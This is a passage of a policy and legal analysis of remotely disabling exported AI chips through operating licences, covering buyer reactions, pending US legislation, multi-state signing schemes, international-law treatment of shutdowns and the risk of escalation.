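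A state with its own chip industry could be much less exposed. Suppose that when the change comes China has 6 million H100-equivalents that need no permission, makes another 2 million a year and imports 1 million a year with locks. Three years later it has 12 million without locks and 3 million with them. Stopping the 3 million would remove 20 per cent of its computing power, which it could make up in one and a half to two and a half months. If it made only 500,000 a year, the loss would be 29 per cent and the recovery would take two to four months. Either way, the authority could stop only the chips that China had agreed to buy with locks.

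## Would a state buy chips that another government can switch off?

If a state never buys chips with a lock, the authority has nothing to revoke. No such chips are known to be on sale, so the closest evidence is how governments and companies have reacted to suspected off switches, proposals for openly disclosed ones, and export rules on other products.

### China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips

At the end of July 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to a meeting over concerns about an American proposal to build tracking functions into exported chips, according to the Taipei Times. Nvidia replied that its products had no back doors, meaning hidden ways past a device's normal security checks. The proposal was then only a White House recommendation and some bills in Congress, and nobody had settled the technical requirements.

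A week later Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese. The statement describes kill switches as controls that can remotely disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent, and compares a GPU that has one to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia argues that hackers and hostile states could use kill switches too. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it.

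The security argument also applies to operating licences, which are only as secure as the authority's signing key. The argument about consent is weaker, because a buyer would know about the licence before paying. Nvidia also had sales to protect, as China provided $17 billion, or 13 per cent, of its revenue in the year to January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

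China's dealings over the H200 in 2026 are harder to interpret. In January, the Commerce Department issued its conditions for licensing sales, including that exporters certify that shipments to China would not cause a shortage in the United States (Bloomberg Law, *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). Nvidia had hoped to start shipping before mid-February, with an initial 5,000 to 10,000 modules, or about 40,000 to 80,000 chips (Reuters, in Virginia Business). But it was mid-March before two senior Democrats said they had reviewed the first licence (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats*, 2026). Nvidia then confirmed an order and restarted production after a few months of uncertainty from Beijing (Tom's Hardware, *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*).

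Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, but said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. If all of that revenue had come from H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 80,000 of them, less than a tenth of the roughly one million that one estimate had allowed for.

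The H200 doesn't need an operating licence, so Beijing's hesitation to buy it was not a response to a known off-switch. Beijing may have suspected a hidden one or wanted to save customers for Huawei, and Washington's conditions also slowed sales. Still, a government that delays buying chips with no known off-switch would probably be more reluctant to buy chips that openly need American permission to run.

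### Would a lock drive buyers away?

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to operating licences soon after RAND and CNAS proposed them in 2024. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, Castro gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 GPUs and then sells them to a Chinese firm. Refusing further licences would make those GPUs useless, as the proposals intend. But honest buyers would also know that Washington could shut down their clusters, and Castro expects even close allies to resent this. Buyers would turn to foreign competitors, leaving American firms with less money for research.

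Castro adds that American officials object when China holds the switch. They have worried that it could remotely disable cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. This suggests that large states will try to keep foreign switches out of equipment they consider vital. It is weaker evidence about ordinary buyers, since the ports had bought the cranes anyway.

Satellites are a precedent for buyers avoiding American parts. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, known as ITAR. Foreign manufacturers developed a supply chain without American components and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a congressman who voted for the 1998 law and opposes the new chip bills. The article also attributes a rise in Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China,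 from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, to American export controls. None of the American chips Huawei was competing with had a lock, so the rise can't show how much a lock would add to this effect.

Supporters of built-in controls reply that the buyer might otherwise get no American chips at all. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that security mechanisms could allow faster and larger shipments to partner countries. Six companies made a similar case to congressional leaders, predicting more sales and quicker export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both arguments were for location checks. An operating licence imposes more on the buyer, so the exporter would have to offer more in return.

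The strength of this reply depends on what else the buyer can get. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which supports tighter controls. Suppose a chip would normally run for four years, and the buyer thinks the authority will cut it off at a constant rate of *q* per year. The expected working life is then

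(1 − e^(−4q)) / q

The table compares a locked American chip with an unlocked Huawei chip that runs for the full four years. It leaves out price and reserves of licences.

| Expected rate of cut-off (*q*) | Expected working life | Work lost | Work done, compared with a Huawei chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 3.9 years | 2% | 4.9 times |
| 0.05 a year | 3.6 years | 9% | 4.5 times |
| 0.2 a year | 2.8 years | 31% | 3.4 times |
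| 0.5 a year | 1.7 years | 57% | 2.2 times |

On these figures, a buyer that expects a cut-off after two years on average (*q* = 0.5) gets more than twice as much work from the locked chip as from the Huawei chip. The Huawei chip is better only if the buyer expects a cut-off within about ten months. A buyer that chose it would therefore have to be very distrustful, or care about something other than the average amount of computing.

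Governments do care that all the locked chips would stop at about the same time, probably during a dispute with the authority, when the state might need them most. An army can't treat that as one business risk among many, as a bank can. A government could let its companies buy locked chips while its armed forces used domestic ones, so a refusal would hurt the companies but not disrupt military work.

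A state with no chip industry can't divide its work this way unless it has enough older chips. Licences would therefore sell best in places like the Gulf and worst in China, the main target of American export controls. The bargain also fails wherever a buyer can get a similar chip without a lock. A Chinese company that could buy an ordinary H200, legally or from smugglers, would have no reason to accept one that needed American permission.

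### What American law would require

American law doesn't require AI chips to have an off-switch, and the bill closest to passing would not change that. The version of the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have required location checks within 180 days of enactment. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included disabling them.

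Later versions moved away from disabling chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) drops the study of changing how chips work. It adds that nothing in the section directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

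Under this wording, Commerce would have no instruction to require a kill switch, but the same list preserves the department's other powers under export-control law. A future administration might therefore try to use those powers to require operating licences, although chipmakers would probably challenge it.

The June text would also let Commerce accept regular inspections, or statements from a reliable company that its chips are all accounted for, instead of electronic location checks. It would not direct the department to require a location check that needed physical changes to the chip. The department's final rule would be due a year after the act became law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passed, which would be the end of 2030 if Congress passed it in December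 2026.

Under the June text, Commerce would have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, and could waive the security requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. If enough buyers turned to Huawei, a waiver would be easier to justify.

Industry groups opposed even location checks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that hurried legislation could damage trust in American chips (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*). CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to have technical experts evaluate the proposals before imposing new requirements. In November, industry executives said that tracking rules would discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

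Their lobbying did not keep the act out of the defence bill. The last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026, Eastland's sources said, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had strengthened support for tighter controls. They also said the bill had changed little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House can still ask for changes. The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop Nvidia from selling chips as powerful as its Blackwells to China for at least 18 months.

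### Foster's licence bill and Nvidia's new rule

Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He supported the Chip Security Act, which included only the tracking. In November 2026 he announced that he would propose operating licences for advanced GPUs the following year. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

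If that check required a licence only for connecting to the internet, an isolated state could ignore it. If chips needed a licence to start up, as in Foster's 2025 plan, or to exchange data with other chips, isolation wouldn't help once the last licence ran out. Foster's party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Such a law could cover existing chips only if their owners agreed to modify them.

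Foster also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that this is one lawmaker's account, that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company didn't respond when asked to confirm the claim.

Less than three weeks later, Nvidia adopted a form of tracking itself. On 30 November 2026 it announced that Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a data centre has and where they are, would no longer be optional for some AI cloud providers outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia would also visit sites after delivery.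 In August 2025 Nvidia had said that phone features such as remote wiping were acceptable, unlike kill switches, because they were optional and under the user's control.

Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches, because its Fleet Intelligence software cannot disable a chip. A government that seized a data centre running the software could delete it and keep computing. The only penalty Nvidia could impose would be to stop supplying the provider.

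Castro thought the fixed set, the RAND proposal to limit which chips can work together, would be much less controversial than licensing. Buyers would probably accept it more readily because nobody could tighten the limit after the sale. For the same reason, it would give the authority little power over a state that turned hostile.

### Designs that buyers can inspect

If a chipmaker published the lock's design, buyers could check that the lock did only what the seller said. They could also compare published firmware with the fingerprints in a chip's attestation. This would partly answer China's complaint about hidden functions. The state would remain just as dependent, though, because its licences would still expire.

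Publishing only the lock's design would not show the buyer whether the rest of the chip contained another switch. Publishing the whole GPU design would reveal Nvidia's most valuable secrets to its competitors. The chipmaker might instead let the buyer's engineers study the full design in a guarded building. They would then have to check that the delivered chips matched it. If someone had altered 1 per cent of a shipment, taking apart 300 randomly chosen chips would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99^300). At $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost $9 million.

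Inspection would also help a state that wanted to break the lock. Petrie's main security blocks hold no secrets, so publishing their design would not reveal a key, but it would save engineers the work of finding the blocks. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips cost $55,000 each to unlock. If the published design halved the $500 million research cost, unlocking would cost $30,000 per chip, the same as buying a new one. It would be better to publish before production begins than after the chips have shipped, because outside experts might find flaws that the chipmaker could still fix, which would partly offset the help to attackers.

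### Licences that several states sign

A buyer may fear the lock itself less than the chance that one government will use it in anger. Requiring signatures from several states makes theft harder, but the number required also determines how easily one of them can cut a buyer off.

Suppose five states can sign licences, including the buyer, which always signs its own. The other four decide independently. If the buyer breaks the agreement, each refuses to sign with a probability of 70 per cent. If the buyer has done nothing wrong, each refuses with a probability of 10 per cent, perhaps because of a trade dispute.

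| Signatures needed | Others who must refuse to stop the chips | Chance of stopping a buyer that broke the agreement | Chance of stopping one that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 24% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 65% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 99% | 34% |

A single authority that behaved like one of these members would have a 70 per cent chance of stopping a dishonest buyer's chips and a 10 per cent chance of stopping an honest buyer's. Requiring three signatures therefore cuts the risk to an honest buyer to 0.4 per cent, while barely reducing the chance of stopping a dishonest one. If the exporter insisted on all five signatures, any member could stop the chips, so the buyer would be worse off than with a single authority.

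Real governments don't decide independently, though. If two of the other four were firm allies of the buyer, the buyer would always have three signatures, and the exporter could never stop the buyer's chips under the three-signature rule. A likely enemy would try to bring its allies into the group before it agreed to buy. If the keys were part of the circuits, the exporter also couldn't remove a member's key from chips already sold, even if that member changed sides. The exporter could still decide alone to stop supplying new chips.

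### Locks on everyone's chips

An exporter could make the arrangement more equal by putting locks on its own chips and giving the buyer a share in licensing them. The buyer would need the power to refuse licenses in return, because a lock on American chips that only Washington could open would not reassure anyone else.

American policy doesn't offer mutual locks. The requirements in the June text of the Chip Security Act do not extend to chips in the United States. Even if Congress accepted mutual locks, Nvidia is an American company and could make new chips without them during a long dispute. A buyer with no chip industry could not, so its power to retaliate would fade over time.

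Mutual locks would let the buyer retaliate if the authority refused to renew its licences. If the authority had 10 million locked chips and the buyer had 1 million, and each stopped all of the other's, the authority would lose ten times as much computing as the buyer. It might still refuse if the buyer were doing something extremely dangerous, but probably not if the buyer had only broken a limit on the size of one training run. The buyer could also secretly unlock its own chips first, so that only the authority's chips would stop.

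If the agreement covered only imported chips, a state like China could lose them and still have most of its computing power. If it also required locks on chips the buyer made itself, the authority could in principle stop nearly all of the buyer's computing by refusing authorization. To be confident that these chips were locked, the authority would need inspectors in the buyer's chip factories, and a state that openly left the agreement could expel them and start making unlocked chips.

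### Long reserves

The last way to reassure buyers is to let them hold a large reserve of licences. A 30-day reserve would protect a buyer from a sudden decision that the authority soon reverses. It would have covered the week in 2025 when Ukraine lost American targeting data, or the eight days when Nayara lost its Microsoft services, if those services had run on such licences. A longer reserve would give the buyer time to negotiate or look for another supplier.

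Long reserves suit licences that the buyer can store as files, which rules out Petrie's design with nonces.

A longer reserve reduces what the authority can withhold. If a chip would otherwise run for five years and the authority refuses new licences after the first year, a 90-day reserve still lets it withhold 75 per cent of the chip's lifetime work. With a one-year reserve it can withhold 60 per cent, and with a two-year reserve 40 per cent. A long reserve also delays the effect of a refusal, so chips with two years of licences would run through a six-month crisis without interruption.

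A long reserve also gives the state's engineers more time to bypass the lock. If they needed two years, a two-year reserve would keep the chips running until they finished, even if they started only on the day of the refusal.

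## Is switching off a state's chips lawful pressure or an attack?

No treaty in force deals specifically with switching off another state's chips, and no international court is known to have ruled on it. Lawyers must therefore apply general rules developed for soldiers, mines and trade embargoes. Under those rules, letting a chip's licence run out is usually lawful if the buyer was told about the licence, even if the authority that issues it means to hurt the state. Many governments consider it unlawful to send a command that disables machines in another country, but doing so would rarely be an armed attack unless people died or essential services collapsed.

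### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs.

The leading judgment on what both articles cover is *Nicaragua v. United States* (International Court of Justice, 1986), which concerned American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court found that the United States had used force by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, attacking ports and oil installations, and arming and training the rebels. Giving the rebels money was unlawful interference but not force. The court treated an armed attack as a graver use of force, judged by an operation's "scale and effects", so a minor border clash would not count.

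The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, uses the same test for computers, comparing the effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons. If 10,000 chips halt and nobody is hurt, the result looks more like an embargo than a bombing. Article 41 of the Charter supports this comparison because it lists the interruption of trade, radio and "other means of communication" among measures that do not involve armed force. But that article describes the Security Council's powers and doesn't define force for every purpose.

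The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that does great harm but destroys nothing can be an armed attack. Some would treat severe effects on critical infrastructure as one, according to *Cyber operation against the power grid*, a legal scenario from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

### Pressure without force

A state also may not coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Nicaragua argued that the United States had done this when it stopped aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice did not regard these steps as unlawful intervention, although the United States openly wanted Nicaragua to change its policies. The court added that a state need not keep trading longer than it wants to, unless a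 treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it.

Lawyers call a hostile but lawful act "retorsion". The United Nations International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) gives embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples.

A treaty can make the same act unlawful. The United States and Nicaragua had a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce that either could end with a year's notice. The United States gave notice on the day it declared the embargo, so the treaty still applied, and the court held that the embargo broke it. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the court was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary.

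The court contrasted this wording with that of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a government take certain measures that it "considers necessary" for its security. That looser wording would help an authority defend a refusal of licences at the World Trade Organization. China has already brought a dispute there over American chip export controls, according to *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*.

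### Answering one breach with another

An act that would otherwise be unlawful may be lawful as a countermeasure, which is a response to another state's breach of international law. Under the 2001 articles, only a state injured by the breach may take countermeasures, and it must first demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate. Its aim must be to secure compliance, not to punish. The response must be proportionate, end once the other state complies, and as far as possible allow both states to resume their former obligations. It may not involve force or infringe fundamental human rights.

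A government that wrongly believes another state has committed a breach is responsible for what it does in response. Even a real breach does not justify every response. In 1997, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting the Danube after Hungary broke a treaty.

The requirement of injury would be awkward for a chip authority. If a state used its chips to attack a neighbour's banks, the neighbour would be the injured party, not the distant country that made the chips. The International Law Commission called countermeasures by uninjured states controversial and left open whether they are lawful.

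### When a lost function counts as damage

Governments disagree about whether operations that are neither forcible nor coercive are lawful. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes one view that such an intrusion may be unfriendly but breaks no rule, and another that it can violate the target's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory.

The Tallinn Manual takes the second view, but only for intrusions with certain effects. Its experts agreed that an operation violates sovereignty if someone has to repair or replace physical parts. They also accepted that a loss of function without physical damage can sometimes be enough, but could not agree on the threshold. A command that burned out a chip's circuits would clearly qualify, but one that halted a chip until it was restarted or given a new licence file would fall into the disputed area.

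Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts states' published positions by how much each requires before an intrusion becomes unlawful. The table applies those positions to chips.

| Position | Held by | A command that halts chips without the owner's agreement | A disclosed licence left to lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is unlawful | France, African Union, Austria | Unlawful | No access, so no violation |
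| Physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions is needed | Japan, most Western states | Probably unlawful, clearly so if parts need replacing | Function lost, but no operation in the state's territory |
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule | United Kingdom | Unlawful if it is coercive or forcible | Unlawful only if it is coercive |
| No clear commitment | United States | Unlawful "in certain circumstances", which it has not fully defined | Probably lawful |

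Kurosaki thinks that customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding, is moving towards the first position. That position has considerable support from the African Union, which speaks for 55 states. But customary law also depends on the conduct of the states most affected, and Britain and the United States, which Kurosaki singles out for protecting their freedom to operate abroad, have not accepted the rule. They may come to want it, since they now treat their own AI systems as assets to protect.

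### A disclosed licence runs out

The authority's legal case is strongest when the chips were sold under written terms that set 30-day licences and list the grounds for refusal. If the state breaches those terms, the authority stops signing new licences. It sends nothing into the state's territory, and the *Nicaragua* judgment supports treating the refusal as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

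The comparison with an embargo is imperfect because Nicaragua lost future trade, while the chips' owner would lose the use of something it has already paid for. An authority could reply that the buyer never had a right to unlimited use, because it bought a chip with a 30-day permission.

That reply fails if the authority has promised to keep renewing. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes an assurance that the United Arab Emirates will keep its access to American chips as long as it follows agreed security terms. Officials called the assurance "ironclad", but it is not a law. The more formal and specific such a promise is, the more easily a buyer could argue that it created a legal obligation.

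Whether the refusal is coercive depends partly on what the authority demands in return. Milanovic's *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* describes an "extortion model", in which a state inflicts or threatens harm to extract a concession. Demanding that a state keep to a limit on training runs that it accepted by treaty would not interfere with a free choice, because the state has already given up that choice. It would be closer to extortion to demand that the state recognise a disputed border in return for licences. The court tolerated economic pressure on Nicaragua's foreign policy, but that case concerned sugar, aid and trade, and a state whose public services had stopped could argue that its case was different.

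### A command to chips sold without conditions

Here the buyer owns the chips and has not agreed to remote control, but the authority can halt them through the manufacturer's update service. France and the African Union hold that doing so is unlawful regardless of the effect on the chips. Most Western states would probably also see a violation once 10,000 chips had stopped working.

The authority could still defend the command as a countermeasure. Its argument would be strongest if the state's own hackers had damaged the authority's power companies, the authority had demanded that the hacking stop, and the command could be reversed. Burning out the circuits would be much harder to defend, because the authority could not restore the chips when the hacking ended.

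Even a reversible halt causes permanent losses. At the rent used earlier, $2 per chip per hour, halting 10,000 chips for 30 days loses $14.4 million worth of work, and the chips keep losing value while idle. A long halt therefore begins to resemble the irreparable damage that the International Law Commission classes as punishment.

The legal position also depends on who decided to halt the chips. If a chipmaker acted on its own initiative, the owner's complaint would normally be against the company, under the contract or national law. If a government ordered the halt, that government would be responsible under international law. Chavez proposes that the US government always state which legal power it is using, so that nobody can present a government cut-off as the provider's own enforcement.

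### A hidden switch

A buyer cannot consent to a mechanism it doesn't know about, so the authority loses its main defence from the first case, even if the hidden mechanism works exactly like an operating licence.

It is less clear when the breach happens, because the chipmaker installs the switch at home, before the sale. Most of the Tallinn experts would not treat planting harmful code in another state's systems as a breach until the code caused a loss of function. In the African Union's view, the first unauthorised access would be enough. A hidden timer that stopped the chip on a set date would need no access, so even the African Union's rule might not cover it, although the authority would have deliberately disabled another state's equipment.

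Secrecy also makes a countermeasure harder to justify. The authority could install the switch years before any dispute, but it could justify using it only after the state had committed a breach and the authority had demanded that it stop and offered to negotiate. A covert shutdown that looked like a run of faulty chips would skip the demand and the offer. It also could not easily induce compliance, because the state would not know what it had to do to get its chips working again.

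Some American military lawyers see more room for secret action. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that carefully designed cyber sabotage could slow China's AI development without amounting to force or, depending on the method, prohibited intervention. The claim about force is plausible for chips that simply stop working, but the claim about intervention is open to dispute. States that consider any unauthorised access unlawful would also consider the sabotage unlawful, whether or not it was coercive.

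### Seized and smuggled chips

A state that seizes a foreign company's data centre without compensation will often breach an investment treaty or the customary rules on foreign property. The company's home government could then halt the chips as a countermeasure, provided it first demanded their return and re-enabled them once the state complied. The response would be easy to keep proportionate to the injury, because it would stop only the chips the state had taken.

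The company also has a claim to control the machines, and its engineers probably administered them from abroad before the seizure. But the African Union's rule covers unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on another state's territory. A government that used the company's passwords would have to argue that the owner's permission was enough, and the state holding the building would say that only its own permission counted.

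Smuggling gives the authority a weaker case than it might expect, because a smuggler who breaks the exporting country's law does not necessarily put the importing state in breach of international law. The importing state would be responsible only if the smuggling was its own conduct, for instance because its officials ran the scheme, and it owed the exporting country a duty not to import the chips. No general treaty requires other countries to enforce American export controls. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that the American rule covering certain foreign-made goods is increasingly in tension with international law as the rule expands. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, raises the lack of any international rule governing American power over chip exports.

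The method of stopping smuggled chips therefore matters more than how they arrived. An authority that never licensed a smuggled chip can keep withholding the license. If it sent a disabling command, it would face the same objections as with lawfully sold chips, since sovereignty rules protect the state's territory whether or not the smuggler had legal title to the chips. A hospital that had bought smuggled chips in good faith would be harmed as much as one that had imported chips legally.

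### Disabling that the state agreed to

Under Article 20 of the 2001 articles, a state's valid consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, within the limits of that consent. A state could give this consent in a treaty, which could authorise a disabling command as well as a refusal of licences. If the treaty let an authority disable chips only after inspectors found an illegal training run, the authority could not use that power to win a dispute over fishing.

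The treaty should also settle who decides that a breach has occurred. Otherwise the authority would decide this itself and be responsible for any mistake. The scheme in which three of five states must sign each licence could serve this purpose, but only if the treaty requires members to base their votes on the evidence. If the treaty has a procedure for settling disputes, the authority cannot suspend that procedure as a countermeasure.

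The withdrawal terms are the hardest part of a treaty to draft. If a treaty lets members leave on 90 days' notice but doesn't specify what follows, a departing state can argue that its consent to disabling commands ends on day 90. The authority could still decline to sign new licences after that date, because it would owe the state none. A clause keeping the locks and the agreed powers in force after withdrawal would protect the authority better, but it would also give states another reason not to join.

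The Security Council could act without the state's consent. Under Article 41 it could order all members to stop licensing the state's chips, and Article 25 would oblige them to obey. Any of the five permanent members can veto such an order, so the Council could not impose one on China, Russia or the United States, or on a state that one of the five chose to protect.

### Is withholding permission only an omission?

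People who defend operating licences often compare refusing one with deciding not to sell. The authority sends no signal and enters no network, and the state can still keep, inspect or replace the chip. If nobody has a general right to another government's signature on a licence, withholding it takes nothing the state was entitled to.

Article 2 of the 2001 articles covers an "action or omission", so even an omission is wrongful if the state had a duty to act. A treaty promising licences for five years would create that duty, and failing to issue them would then be a breach.

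Critics can also say that the refusal is only the last step in a series of acts. The authority required the lock, approved its design and allowed the sale, knowing that the chip would stop unless the authority kept helping. A person who plants a bomb that explodes when he stops pressing a button could not excuse himself by saying he merely let go. The comparison shows why the earlier acts matter, but the chip's buyer knew about the lock and agreed to it, and an idle chip injures nobody directly.

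If one chip stops because its 30-day licence has expired and another stops because the authority sent a command on day 30, the owner loses the same amount of work in both cases. Under the rules on sovereignty, the command is more suspect because it enters the owner's system. But if the owner had agreed to the command and had a treaty right to the licence, the command would be lawful and refusing to renew the licence would be unlawful. Lawfulness therefore depends more on what each side was entitled to do than on whether the authority acted or stayed silent.

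### Hospitals, power stations and air defences

The legal answer can depend on what the chips are doing. In CCDCOE's power-grid scenario, planners can reasonably foresee that hospitals will lose power and people will die. A disabling command with similar results would be much closer to a use of force, and possibly an armed attack, than one that stopped a chatbot, even if both commands only switched off processors.

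Most uses fall between those extremes. If a hospital's image-reading software stops, doctors can read the scans themselves, more slowly. If a grid operator relies on AI software to balance supply and demand and has no manual backup, a halt could cause a blackout. The authority will often not know which kind of use it would be stopping, particularly if the chips are offline.

A countermeasure may not infringe fundamental human rights. The commission's commentary cites a United Nations committee that reviewed economic sanctions, including those imposed by single states, and distinguished pressure on a country's rulers from suffering inflicted on its most vulnerable people. That concern would also apply to a lapsed licence if the refusal to renew it were part of a sanctions policy. But the state would share responsibility for harm to a hospital it chose to run on these chips, since it knew when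 the licence would expire.

Chavez suggests rules for the United States to follow when cutting off allies and trusted partners. The government would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, use a full cut-off only as a last resort, and keep AI for essential services such as health care running even then. Existing American rules let the government revoke an export licence without notice.

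An exemption for hospitals would be easy to abuse, because a state could move military work onto the exempt chips. A limit on cluster size, as in flexHEG's fallback rules, would fit better, because the authority would not need to know who was using each chip.

A command that disabled the computers guiding a state's air-defence missiles might break nothing, yet leave its cities open to bombing. On its own, this would be the kind of case that divided the Tallinn experts. If bombers followed within the hour, the shutdown would be part of an armed attack. If the states were already at war, the law of armed conflict would apply instead, and chips that direct missiles would normally be a lawful target.

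### What the target would call it

A target state's reaction will not closely follow these legal distinctions. Castro describes American worries about Chinese port cranes and cars, which did not depend on whether a shutdown would legally count as force. In June 2026 the European Commission's technology chief said one aim of new European legislation was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical systems, and she mainly had an ally in mind.

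That same month, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two most capable models because of a reported security flaw. Chavez calls it the first use of export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. The company disabled the models for everyone, and allied leaders reportedly began discussing a channel for trusted partners to regain access. Washington later reversed the order. The order did not target any one country, but it gave allies a reason to worry about their dependence on American AI.

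Losing chips would probably alarm a hostile state more, and it would know less about the cause. If its chips stopped because their licences had run out, it could check the date and read the terms. After a covert command, it would see only thousands of failed machines and would have to guess whether an invasion was coming. Openly refusing to renew licences is easier to defend in law than a covert shutdown, and easier for the target to interpret correctly.

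The target state's own description of a shutdown also has some legal weight. In *Nicaragua*, the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, but El Salvador did not publicly say it had requested this help until August 1984, years after the American operations began. The International Court of Justice treated the delay as evidence against the American claim. It also held that a state must declare itself the victim of an armed attack and ask for help before allies can use force on its behalf. A government that wanted its allies' armed support after a shutdown would therefore have a reason to call it an armed attack at once, before its engineers had found out what happened.

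## Could the power to switch off chips make a crisis worse?

Yes, it could. A government that would call a shutdown an armed attack might also respond to it as one, and a government that expected a shutdown might act before it happened. But an authority that can let licences expire also has an alternative to hacking or bombing a data centre. Whether the power makes a crisis better or worse depends largely on how much warning the state gets and how much of its computing the authority can stop.

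### When the threat would work

A threat of revocation can change a state's behaviour only if the state would lose a lot, believes the authority would carry out the threat, and expects to keep its chips if it complies.

A Gulf state that relies on licensed imports could lose nearly all its computing power if its chips were switched off. China would lose about a third if every imported chip in the country stopped working, and might make that up in about four months. The threat is therefore weak against China, the state that American officials worry about most.

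The state has some reason to believe the threat, because refusing a licence is cheap. The authority needs no troops and can change its mind the next day. The costs come later, through lost sales and retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build human-level AI, includes a model of a nuclear first strike that shows how much retaliation matters. A strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds

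V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Refusing licences is easier to justify than a strike meant to destroy a rival's weapons before it can retaliate, because the chips stop even if the state retaliates. The gain has to exceed only I + (1 − π) × D, where I is the cost of acting, π is the chance that the state cannot retaliate, and D is the damage if it does. Suppose I is 1 and D is 50. The gain must exceed 6 if the state has a 10 per cent chance of retaliating, and 26 if the chance is 50 per cent. An authority would therefore cut off a state over a much smaller dispute if that state were less able to retaliate, which gives any state with licensed chips a reason to prepare its retaliation in advance.

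For a threat to work, giving way also has to be better for the state than holding out. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND see this as a problem for threats to sabotage AI projects, because a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote and dispute this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The objection applies equally to a threat to stop a state's chips unless the state gives up training large models. But if the authority demands only that the state stop hacking a neighbour's banks, the state can comply and keep all its chips running.

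Research on economic sanctions supports some of this. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of the twentieth-century cases they studied at least partly successful, and about half of those that sought only a modest change of policy. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found that states concede less to rivals than to friends, because they expect a rival to use any concession against them later. Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal within about a week of losing American intelligence, which fits that pattern, though it had also lost military aid. These cases involved trade, aid, finance and data, and none involved stopping machines the target already owned, so they apply to chips only by analogy.

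### What other buyers would learn

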